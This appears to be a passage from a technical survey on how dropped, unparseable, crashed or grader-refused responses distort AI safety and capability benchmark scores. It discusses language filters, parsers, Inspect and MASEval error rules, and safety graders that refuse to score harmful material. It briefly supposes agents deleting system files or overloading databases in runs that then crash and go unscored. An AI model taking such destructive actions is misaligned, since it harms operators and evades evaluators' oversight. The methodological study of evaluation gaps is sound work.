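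English did not always do best in the institutes' tests. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the top-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Unacceptable responses were about as common in Cantonese as in English, but the Cantonese test covered only privacy and intellectual property. It did not include jailbreaks, the category in which other languages did worst.

The size of the gap also depends on the target model. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts in ten African languages and on English versions of the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses from 0 to 100. The team chose it partly because some other graders' safeguards had blocked judgments.

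| Target model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Leaving out these languages would hardly change GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score but would hide most of Llama's weakness, so an English-only comparison would make the two models look much closer than they are.

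A model can also seem cautious in a language because it writes that language poorly. Azime and colleagues found many responses that gave no help only because they were garbled or incomplete, which they call "incidental non-assistance". Graders can mistake such responses for safe ones, so a low rate of unsafe responses in a language may mean that the model can barely write it.

### Language filters on answers

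Evaluators can also filter answers by language. *Action Rules*, a page in the documentation for LatticeFlow AI's commercial AI evaluation platform, gives an example. A language model labels each answer "english" or "non-english", and a rule excludes the non-English answers from the metrics. The stated reason is that the grader can't reliably judge whether an answer in the wrong language is correct.

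The rule applies to the whole task, so excluding an answer to protect the correctness score also removes it from every other score. LatticeFlow AI warns that an overly broad rule "can quietly shrink every number in the task" and advises users to check how many rows are left. The excluded answers stay in the records with their scores, and users can add a metric that counts them.

The example is a question-answering test, but the same rule could bias a safety test. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers to 1,000 English prompts, and 20 of the 50 are in another language. If those are its only non-English answers, the rule removes them and the published unsafe rate is 30/980, or 3.1%, instead of 5%. A second model that always answers in English would have no answers removed, so the rule could also reverse the two models' ranking. A reader who knew that 20 answers were excluded could at least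 work out that the true rate is between 3% and 5%.

Answers in the wrong language are common enough to matter. Vij and colleagues found mixed-language responses in every language they tested except English and French. One response to a Telugu prompt switched between Telugu and English and included invented and unrelated material. If a labelling model must choose between "english" and "non-english", neither label fits a response like that.

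### Checking translations

Multilingual tests often begin as English prompts, and a bad translation can make a valid prompt invalid. For the Cantonese part of the institutes' test, a native speaker had to correct much of the machine translation because it repeatedly used Mandarin instead. A well-translated prompt can also become invalid if the law is different. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotators were applying Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016.

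Evaluators can delete badly translated prompts or repair them. Azime and colleagues had native speakers review the translations and correct the faulty ones. They aimed for 2,000 prompts per language and got between 1,962 and 2,000, so no language fell short by more than 1.9%. They attribute the shortfall to quality filtering and to the generating model's refusal to write some prompts. The refused prompts may have been among the most harmful, but a shortfall this small can't change a failure rate by more than about two percentage points.

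### When leaving a language out is more accurate

Evaluators have a good reason to exclude languages in which their automatic graders are unreliable. In the institutes' test, the grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Its most common error was to accept a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which makes a model look safer than it is.

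Suppose a test has 900 English prompts, 5% of which lead to unsafe responses, and 100 prompts in another language, 12% of which do. The grader makes no mistakes in English.

| Treatment of the 100 other prompts | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Grade them perfectly | 5.7% |
| Exclude them | 5.0% |
| Use a grader that misses half of the unsafe responses | 5.1% |
| Use a grader that misses three-quarters of them | 4.8% |
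| Use a grader that catches them all but also flags a quarter of the safe responses | 7.9% |

Excluding the prompts gives a more accurate overall rate than using either of the last two graders. Evaluators would need human-graded samples in the other language to know which row describes their grader, and many teams have nobody who can provide those samples. Beyer and colleagues point out that writing prompts and checking grades both require people who speak the language. They add that models are trained on different sets of languages, which makes a fair comparison harder.

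Some researchers avoid the grading problem by not asking for a written answer. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, because safety failures and bad grammar can be hard to tell apart in free text in weakly supported languages. This method shows which answer the model prefers, but not what it would write for a user.

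### Narrower claims and separate results

The simplest remedy is for *Chain of Risk* to present its rates as results for English prompts only. The missing French and Hindi prompts would then not bias the rates, because the rates would not be meant to cover those languages. Readers would still learn nothing about other languages, but they could see that the results are limited to English.

Limiting a test's claim to English prompts doesn't account for English prompts that the filter removed by mistake. A filter with a threshold of 0.99 keeps only prompts that one program was almost certain were English, so it may have removed very short prompts, dialect and mixed-language text. A grader that reads English could have scored many of these, so the grader's limits don't justify removing them.

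Evaluators who test several languages can report a separate rate and coverage for each one. Coverage also needs a breakdown by type of harm. The full set in the institutes' test had 699 prompts, but the Cantonese version had only 148, or 21%. A single coverage figure would show that most of the prompts were missing, but only the breakdown would show that these included all 251 jailbreak prompts.

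## Answers that cannot be read and runs that crash

A language filter removes answers that a program has already found. Evaluations also lose responses in which the program can't find an answer. Evaluators call these parse failures, and *AMEL* had almost 6,000. Other cases produce no response because the run crashes first.

### How a program finds an answer

Most scoring programs search for a pattern. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame the people in short scenarios deserved. The permitted answers were "high", "medium", "low" and "no", and the models had to put their choice inside a box, using a typesetting command. The parser worked in four steps:

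1. It found every box in the response.
2. It read the boxes from last to first and took the first permitted answer it met, so a revised answer overrode a draft.
3. If no box held a permitted answer, it took the last permitted word anywhere in the response.
4. If there was no such word, it marked the response invalid.

Step 3 recovers answers that models gave outside the box, but it can also record answers they never gave. If a response ended "She deserves high blame, no question", the parser would record "no".

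The evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, has a similar weakness. As *ABCD* (2026) explains, when the code can't find a phrase like "the answer is B", it takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. In "Sorry, I can't answer that", that letter is the word "I", so the code would record the refusal as a choice of option I.

Some evaluators ask for JSON, a format that labels each value and uses matching brackets and quotation marks. One missing bracket can make the whole response unreadable to a program, even if a person could see the answer at once. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), a study of clinical notes, reports that when the program couldn't find any structured object in a response, the cause was usually that the model had repeated the same text endlessly.

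Evaluators can avoid parsing by not letting the model write an answer. They show it a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities it gives to the option letters as its next token. If *x* is the prompt and the options are *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a_i} P(a_i\mid x)$$

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways that reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities can go wrong. The model's full response may begin "I believe the answer is A", in which case its first token would be "I" rather than an option letter. Or the model may give "A" a high probability only because many English sentences start with that word. In an early test, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token choice of Llama 2 7B differed from its written answer 51.4% of the time. First-token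 scoring also records an answer when the model would have refused, so a test that relies on it has no parse failures and cannot detect refusals.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 beat Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% when scored by token probabilities, but lost by 45.7% to 85.9% when scored by written answers.

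Parse failures also vary widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 98.7% of one small EuroLLM model's answers to a set of easy science questions, but on almost none from the next larger model in the family. A language model can often extract answers that pattern matching misses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a language model, with pattern matching as a backup, and had to exclude only 71 of 102,048 responses.

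### What an unreadable response means for safety

Programs label very different responses "unparseable". The right way to count each one depends on what the model did and what the test is for.

| What the program received | In a test of harmful requests | In a test of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Usually the safe result | The model may have the ability but did not show it |
| Hedged or contradictory answer | Safe or unsafe, depending on what it gives away | Possibly evidence of partial ability |
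| Long answer with no marked conclusion | Possibly a complete harmful answer | Possibly a correct solution |
| Text that reached the length limit | Possibly harmful already, or about to be | Possibly an unfinished solution |
| Answer in the wrong language | Unknown until someone reads it | Unknown until someone reads it |
| Empty output | Harmless to the user, but possibly a software fault | No evidence of ability either way |
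| Block by the provider's filter | The product was safe, but the model behind it is untested | The model's ability is unknown |

Suppose a model responds to 500 harmful requests. The parser can read 440 of the responses, 22 of which are unsafe. The other 60 consist of 28 refusals, 12 long sets of harmful instructions that reached the length limit, 8 responses that the provider blocked, 6 pieces of gibberish, and 6 empty responses from failed connections.

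| Treatment of the 60 responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Call them all invalid and drop them | 5.0% |
| Call them all safe | 4.4% |
| Call them all unsafe | 16.4% |
| Count the 12 sets of instructions as unsafe, drop the failed connections and count the rest as safe | 6.9% |

The last treatment measures the product as users encounter it. An evaluator who wanted to measure the model without the provider's filter would also drop the eight blocks, which raises the rate to 7.0%.

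Four models gave 37,660 responses in C-SafeQA, a safety benchmark, and three of the responses were empty. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled these three as safe refusals because they gave no harmful help, but added that the label doesn't mean an empty response is useful. With so few cases, any other rule would have given almost the same rates.

The same rule would be risky in a test with a software fault. One benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited ended each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before it wrote any answer, so its outputs were empty. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. In a safety test that counts empty responses as refusals, the fault would have given the model a nearly perfect record.

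A scoring program can even grade an error message as an answer. Another benchmark in the audit allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for option letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. A safety grader would presumably have marked those error messages as harmless.

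### How studies count unreadable answers

Researchers handle unreadable answers in at least three ways. Many drop them. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how agents behave in games with mixed motives, gives an episode a score of zero if the agent's actions are missing or invalid. *ABCD* picks a random option when the model gives no answer. If a model gives readable answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 75% if researchers drop the unreadable answers, 60% if they score them as zero, and about 65% if they replace them with random picks.

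Yu and colleagues dropped 1.51% of responses and reported the share of valid ones for every model, task and style of prompt. The overall figure doesn't show the large differences between models. Most of the commercial models gave valid answers every time, but InternLM2.5 1.8B, a small open model, gave a valid judgment of blame only 81.6% of the time when prompted to reflect on its first answer and revise it. Its valid answers agreed with the human ones 22.0% of the time. Agreement would be 17.9% if the missing answers were all wrong and 36.3% if they were all right, so we can't tell whether the model did better than the 25% it would get by guessing.

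The losses were much larger in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, in which Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to rate invented people, such as job applicants and would-be tenants, on numbered scales. They dropped responses that gave no clear single number, including some refusals. The share dropped ranged from 0.0% to 77.4%, depending on the model and the task. The highest figure came from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained to follow instructions. On the hiring task, they dropped about 59,000 of its 76,800 responses.

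The instruction-tuned version of the same model lost 1.9% of its answers on that task, but 13.7% on one that asked how socially close it could be to various immigrants. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models lost none. Weeber and colleagues found that a few of the invalid answers from instruction-tuned models were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. If a model refuses to rate some groups more often than others, the remaining ratings won't show it, as Kashif and colleagues found in their audit of mental health prompts. Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that in another of their tests, large differences in parse rates between models can shift the scores.

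*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded the 1.3% of responses that its parser failed on. These responses contained contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper supports the exclusion by attributing these problems to the models rather than to the parser. That seems like a reason to keep the responses, because if the models caused the failures, leaving them out makes the models look more accurate than they were.

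Counting every unreadable answer as wrong can be worse, however. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the parser could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's own rule was to drop unreadable answers, which gave a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. When the team ran the model again with a standard prompt and a better way of extracting answers, it scored 70.9%. The 100% score was closer to this than the 0.2% score, but only by luck, because changing the denominator can't correct for a parser that misses almost every answer.

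### The scoring rules in Inspect

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has written rules for these cases. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scoring program can give a verdict on the model, raise an error because something broke, or mark a case "unscored" because it ran properly but got no verdict. The documentation illustrates the rules with four cases:

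| Case | What happened | Value | Counts towards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict from the grader | "Not a number" | No |

The reported accuracy is 1/2, or 0.5. Inspect also reports two scored cases and one unscored case. It records the error separately, in the log of the third case, so the two counts add up to only three of the four cases. Two of the four cases have no score, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

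An optional setting scores whatever the model had done before an error. If case 3 had crashed while the model was still working, and the scorer had judged the unfinished work incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3. UK AISI offers this setting for evaluations in which a crash is a meaningful result. The scorer must be able to handle incomplete records, because if it fails on one, the case again has an error and no score.

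Inspect's standard pattern-matching scorers mark a badly formatted answer incorrect and keep it in the denominator, with a code that gives the reason. Inspect also has a "no answer" label for empty outputs and detected refusals, but these count as zero too, and the default averaging discards the label. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that refused to write an exploit would get the same score as one that tried and failed.

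### Stopping, tolerating and retrying

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error and saves the cases it has finished. This is inconvenient, but it makes errors hard to ignore. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains how evaluators can instead allow errors in a certain share of cases, such as 10%, or in a certain number, such as five, or tell Inspect never to stop. With these settings, Inspect leaves the failed cases unscored and shows a warning to the person running the test, but readers of the published result may not see it.

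Some agents hang every time evaluators restart them. Inspect therefore has an option that records the stuck cases as errors and marks the whole log "success" if every expected case then has a final result. Here, "success" means only that nothing is left to run. Evaluators can set a maximum number of stuck cases so that an outage affecting most of the test doesn't look like a completed run.

Retrying crashed runs avoids missing cases but can bias the score. UK AISI warns that if certain inputs trigger a bug in an agent, the agent gets extra attempts at those inputs. Suppose that on one kind of task an agent succeeds 30% of the time, fails 20% of the time and crashes 50% of the time. If each crash counts as a failure, its success rate is 30%. With up to three retries after a crash, the rate rises to 56%, and with unlimited retries it approaches 60%, the same rate the evaluator would get by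 excluding crashed runs. UK AISI advises checking whether results on the retried cases differ from the rest.

Repeating each case can also hide missing scores. Evaluators often run each prompt several times and average the results. If one attempt is correct and another is unscored, Inspect's default average for that prompt is 1.0, and the summary lists one scored case and no unscored ones. If evaluators sent 100 harmful requests to a model five times each, and the grader could read only one response to each request, the summary would show 100 scored cases and none missing, although 400 of the 500 attempts had no score. The missing scores would appear in the logs of individual attempts but not in the summary.

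### Blocks by the provider

A provider's safety filter can stop a request before the model answers it. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Claude 5 models have classifiers that can do this, and Inspect receives the block as an ordinary response with a special code. Unless the evaluator changes the settings, the case usually scores zero, as if the model had failed the task.

Evaluators can set Inspect to treat a refusal as an error. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation. If Inspect is also set to continue after errors, refusals are left out of the denominator. A model with 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 refusals on 100 hacking tasks then scores 50%, compared with 40% when refusals count as zero.

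A third setting sends blocked requests to another model. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer when the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5. The evaluator then gets a readable answer, but it comes from a model they may not have meant to test, and this happens on the requests that the classifiers rated most dangerous. An average over both models' answers wouldn't measure either model, but Inspect records which model gave each answer, so evaluators can separate the results.

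### MASEval and running out of time

MASEval, a framework for testing systems of one or more agents, sorts failures by their source. According to *MASEval* (2026), the paper that introduces it, agent errors count against the score but infrastructure failures do not. The *Exception Handling* page of MASEval's documentation gives an example in which 92 of 100 tasks count towards the score and 60 succeed. The reported success rate is 65.2%, which is 60/92 rather than 60/100. If the eight excluded tasks had run properly, the rate would have been between 60% and 68%.

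The example is hard to check because its list of outcomes ends with 25 tasks unexplained. The list shows 60 successes, 8 agent errors, 5 environment errors and 2 errors in the simulated user. Under the recommended rule, only successes and agent errors should count, which would make the denominator 68.

Inspect would also exclude infrastructure errors if the evaluator set it to continue after them. Inspect and MASEval differ more clearly on time limits. MASEval excludes tasks that time out. In Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, a case that reaches a time, message or token limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and runs out of time on 20, its success rate is 50% by Inspect's rule and 62.5% by MASEval's.

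Generous time limits make this choice less important. Every task in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, has an eight-hour limit, and the leading models now rarely or never reach it. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and responses that exceed the output limit.

### Deciding who caused the failure

Inspect and MASEval both apply an attribution rule, which counts a failure if the model caused it but not if the test equipment did. The case for this rule is strong, because a dropped connection is not evidence about a model, and counting it as a failure would penalise any model that was tested while the connection was unreliable. Fixing the rule in software also keeps evaluators from looking at the results and then deciding case by case which crashes to excuse. Many infrastructure failures are temporary, so evaluators can rerun those tasks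 instead of losing them.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows what can happen without such a rule. It compared two ways of running the same nine models on an airline customer-service test. Tool-Calling was written for the test, while Generalist was meant for many kinds of tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and Generalist often finished without triggering this. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that the grader had scored 98% of the Tool-Calling conversations but only 51% of the Generalist ones. The leaderboard stored the ungraded conversations as failures.

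On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, the Generalist trailed by 13 percentage points. Liu replayed the saved actions and graded the missing conversations under the test's own rules, which raised the Generalist's success rate from 30% to 43% and closed the gap. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. But in 23 of the newly graded successes, the task required a change and the agent had made it.

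Leaving out the ungraded conversations, as the attribution rule suggests, would also have misled readers. If the grader scored about 51% of conversations on those 41 tasks too, the Generalist succeeded in roughly 59% of the graded ones. In that case, it would have falsely appeared about 15 points ahead instead of 13 points behind, because the ungraded conversations went worse than the graded ones. Liu's correction worked because the missing scores could be recovered from the saved actions.

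It can also be hard to tell whether the model or the evaluation setup caused a failure. Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its output limit on Terminal-Bench. It used 21.6 billion tokens there in total, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, which suggests the model was at fault, but the team also says it had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs. Badly formatted answers raise the same problem. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test whether models follow a format. On one of them, a cybersecurity model scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer exactly, but 80.0% when it only had to begin with the answer. Under Inspect's rule, such failures would count against the model unless the evaluator chose a more lenient pattern.

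The attribution rule is most likely to hide a safety problem when an agent's own action causes the crash. MASEval's documentation suggests assigning fault by whether the agent's input was valid. If an agent passes text where a tool expects a number, the agent is at fault, but if the input is valid and the tool then fails, the infrastructure is at fault. The documentation's example is an agent that sends a correct query to a database just before the connection times out. It would be unfair to blame the agent for the timeout.

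But a valid input can also cause the damage. An agent might overload a database by requesting every record, or use a valid command to delete files that the test machine needs to keep running. The worst runs are the most likely to crash before the grader can score them. Suppose an agent deletes system files in 10 of 200 runs, and 6 of those 10 crash. If the evaluator excludes the 6 as infrastructure failures, the published rate of destructive behaviour is 4/194, or 2.1%, instead of 5%.

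Excluding runs that crash because of memory limits can also remove hard cases. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes tests on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench in which the software shut down any task that used too much memory. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict limits and 0.5% with no limit. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway, so excluding them would make the agent look more capable than it was.

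Evaluators can investigate a crash by rerunning the task on a machine with more memory. An agent that only needed more memory will probably finish, but one that deletes system files can still crash the machine. If evaluators keep a record of each run up to the crash, they can also check it for deletions and count them, however the software labeled the error.

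## When the grader gives no score

A run can finish normally and produce a readable response but still get no score because the grader refuses to give one. Language models used as graders have safety training too, and safety tests contain the material they are trained to avoid. In Emmerson and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score most of the responses about weapons of mass destruction.

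### How a refusal goes unnoticed

A grader has to read the harmful request, the target model's response and the scoring instructions. A request to score a weapon-making guide contains many of the same words as a request to write one, so it can trigger the grader's safety training or a separate filter run by the provider. The grader may then write a refusal instead of a score, or the provider may block the request and return nothing.

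Web services attach a status code to every reply. Code 200 means success, and much evaluation software retries a request or reports an error only when the code indicates a failure. Menezes and colleagues, who built the Brazilian Portuguese model Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, point out that Anthropic's service returns refusals with code 200. A score can then disappear in four steps:

1. The evaluation program sends the grader a prompt, a response and scoring instructions.
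2. The service returns code 200, a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and little or no text.
3. The program finds no score in the text and leaves the entry blank.
4. The averaging code skips the blank entry and divides by the number of scores it has.

No step in this sequence counts as an error, so nobody gets a warning. Providers also label refusals differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A program that recognises only one of these labels would report no refusals from the other providers' graders.

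### The missing items in Manacá's safety scores

Menezes and colleagues found the problem when they used Claude to grade six models on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots. The safety category had six items, each scored from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score two of them no matter what the target model had written, so every model's safety average covered four items instead of six. The averages were correct for those four, but nothing indicated to readers that the other two had no scores.

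The team then searched its older reports and found the same refusals in all eight earlier sets of results from this test. It did not change the scores, but the reports now give the number of scored items beside each average and the number of grader refusals for each model.

A third of the safety category was missing, and nobody had noticed. But this doesn't show that the models would have done worse on the missing items. Claude refused to grade those items whatever the response was, so its refusals aren't evidence of how the models behaved. All six models also lost the same two items, so the comparison on the other four is still fair.

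Worst-case bounds show how much the two items could matter:

| Model | Average of the four scored items | Possible average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Tucano2-qwen | 9.75 | 6.8 to 9.8 |
| Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 | 9.00 | 6.3 to 9.3 |
| Best of the other four | 4.75 | 3.5 to 6.5 |

The top two models would almost certainly have stayed ahead of the rest, but the missing scores could have changed which of them came first. Menezes and colleagues say that four items are too few to rank one above the other anyway. Their main safety result comes from the separate set of 218 prompts, which they scored by searching for refusal phrases, so Claude's refusals did not affect it.

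### Refusals on ordinary medical text

Graders can also refuse to grade harmless material. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing the instructions changed the verdicts of 25 graders. In one task, the grader had to choose which of two passages better answered a question about COVID-19. Given the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 none.

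The team counted refusals separately from parse failures, which it calls malformed output. Sonnet's 1,000 requests produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed responses. Counting the refusals as malformed would raise Sonnet's format failure rate from 22.4% of the requests it did not refuse to 41.7% of all requests. A better parser might recover verdicts from some malformed responses, but a refusal contains no verdict.

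Malformed output and refusals also need different treatment in the score. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a grader gave the same verdict under both wordings. They counted malformed output as a disagreement and excluded refusals. If they had counted refusal as a third verdict, a grader that refused everything would have received a perfect consistency score.

Because refusals were left out, the three Claude models were compared on different questions. To check whether this mattered, the team recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that every grader had answered under both wordings, and the estimates moved by less than one percentage point. That is reassuring, but those 187 items exclude everything Sonnet refused, so the check can't show how Sonnet would have judged them.

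Sonnet's reported consistency was 58.4%, but the true figure could be anywhere between the worst-case bounds of 48.6% and 74.6%. Rewording the instructions can change whether a grader answers, so leaving out refusals also selects on an outcome.

### Refusals on unsafe prompts in African languages

The largest losses come from AFRIGUARD, the test in ten African languages. Before choosing a grader, Azime and colleagues tried three candidates and counted the judgments that failed or that a provider blocked, even after up to three retries:

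| Grader | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 of 350 (3.4%) | 40 of 370 (10.8%) | 335 of 533 (62.9%) | 408 of 576 (70.8%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 | 48 of 931 (5.2%) | 354 of 976 (36.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 | 1 of 928 (0.1%) | 1 of 928 (0.1%) |

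The team summarises this as a loss of "up to 70%" on unsafe prompts in African languages, but that figure applies only to Claude Fable 5. The paper describes a sample of 50 prompts per language, or 500 per model, and doesn't explain why the totals in its table are larger.

These losses change what an average measures. Unsafe prompts made up 61% of the African-language judgments requested from Claude Fable 5 but only 34% of those it completed, so an overall safety score from this grader would depend mostly on how the target models handled safe prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost a much larger share of the unsafe prompts in African languages than in English. A comparison between the languages would partly reflect which prompts it graded.

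With losses this large, worst-case bounds would be almost useless. Suppose Claude Fable 5 found 17 unsafe responses among the 168 it graded for unsafe African-language prompts (the 17 is invented). The published rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 74%.

The table sorts the missing scores by prompt, not by what the target model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the blocked responses were worse than the others. If the prompt alone triggers the block, every target model loses the same cases. If harmful text in the response triggers it, the least safe model has the most failures removed and may look safer than the other models. An evaluator could test this by giving the grader each prompt with a refusal and again with a harmful answer, then comparing how often it returns a score for each.

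### Unmatched verdicts and missing files

Verdicts can also be lost when the grader doesn't refuse. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade comments on 366 faulty programs written by students. Each grader had to copy out a comment and its line number, then label the comment valid or invalid. If the copy didn't match the original, the scoring program couldn't link the verdict to a comment. About 18,000 of 193,000 judgments (9.7%) ended up without a label, mainly because of such mismatches and other formatting errors. Looser matching reduced the share to 3.5%.

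The missing labels had a large effect when the team combined the graders' votes. A comment counted as valid only if at least eight of the 14 graders labeled it valid, so a missing label counted as a vote against it. Compared with human labels, the largest error in any model's score fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points after the repair.

A different voting rule, under which four graders were enough to reject a comment, worked better. Missing votes hardly mattered, and the largest error after the repair was 2.8 points. This rule in effect treats a missing vote as a vote to accept the comment, which was usually correct because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. But the rule could be dangerous in a safety test. If it took four graders to flag a response as unsafe, every refusal to grade would in effect be a vote for "safe", and graders may refuse most often when the material is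 harmful.

Whole files of scores can go missing too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They used the moderation tool WildGuard to detect refusals on three outside benchmarks. An audit of their results found 112 missing score files for WildJailbreak and 109 each for HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

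López-Ávila and colleagues' script averages whichever benchmarks have scores, so a missing file can change the average even if the model behaves the same. For example, they quote another training method's unsafe rates as 9.14% on HarmBench, 0.32% on StrongREJECT and 7.35% on WildJailbreak. The average is 5.6%, but it would be 8.2% without StrongREJECT and 3.8% without HarmBench. The team therefore shows average refusal rates only where all the required scores exist, and bases its main comparisons on a different grader.

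Their program also treats unreadable WildGuard output as "not a refusal" and doesn't log it, whereas Inspect would leave it unscored and count it. This default makes the target model look less safe on harmful prompts and better on harmless ones, where answering is the right response. The effect is probably small, since the team found only one unreadable output among about 40,000 prompts when it used WildGuard to build a training set.

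### Retries and new wording

Retrying is the easiest remedy, and it works when a server was briefly overloaded, but it helps much less with refusals. Azime and colleagues still lost 70.8% of Claude Fable 5's judgments on unsafe African-language prompts after retrying, and they stopped testing that grader early to save money.

Rewording the instructions might get a grader to answer, but it can also change the verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that new wording reduced a grader's agreement with itself by an average of 5.7 percentage points on true-or-false questions and 18.1 points on five-point ratings, beyond its normal inconsistency. Menezes and colleagues cite *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), in which the choice of grading prompt changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points. If evaluators use new wording only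 for the refused cases, those cases are judged by a different standard from the rest. Evaluators can measure the difference by regrading some of the other cases with the new wording.

### A second grader

Evaluators can instead send the refused cases to another model, but the second grader may be stricter or more lenient than the first. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, different graders accepted between 75.2% and 97.6% of one model's comments. The human figure was 92.8%.

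Suppose a grader correctly scores 900 of 1,000 responses and finds 45 unsafe. It refuses to score the other 100, of which 40 are unsafe, so the true unsafe rate is 8.5%.

| Treatment of the 100 refused responses | Published unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 5.0% |
| Use a lenient second grader that catches a quarter of the unsafe ones | 5.5% |
| Use a strict second grader that catches them all but also flags a fifth of the safe ones | 9.7% |
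| Have people grade a random 30 and scale up | 8.5% on average, usually between 7% and 10% |

The lenient grader barely improves on dropping the cases, though the published report could now claim full coverage. Evaluators can correct for a grader's leniency if they know its error rates. Jain and colleagues use an equation for this, which applies equally well to unsafe responses. If *u* is the true share of unsafe responses, *s* is the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and *c* is the share of safe responses that it correctly passes, then the share it flags is

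$$r = us + (1-u)(1-c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{r+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

In the example, the strict grader flags 52 of the 100 refused responses. It has *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.8, so *u* = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The lenient grader flags 10 and has *s* = 0.25 and *c* = 1, which also gives *u* = 0.4.

Jain and colleagues estimated such error rates from human labels for five models' comments and used them to predict a sixth model's score. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points. Their method assumes that a grader makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model it grades, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. This assumption is even less certain to hold for refused cases, because error rates measured on ordinary responses may not apply to the most harmful ones.

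Azime and colleagues avoided mixing graders by using GPT-5.6 Sol for every response. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels, depending on the language and the type of label. This supports the choice well, but the reviewers checked labels that Sol had already assigned and covered only three of the ten languages. Sol is also from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, the target model with the highest safety score, and earlier research found that models can favour their own output when grading.

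Some evaluators use a small classifier that cannot refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues, for example, measured unsafe content by comparing the probabilities LlamaGuard gave to "safe" and "unsafe". But such a classifier labels even text in a language it can't read. Azime and colleagues tested several safety classifiers on sorting African-language prompts into safe and unsafe. Nearly half of the classifiers had an F1 score of 53.1% or lower (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect).

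### Human grading

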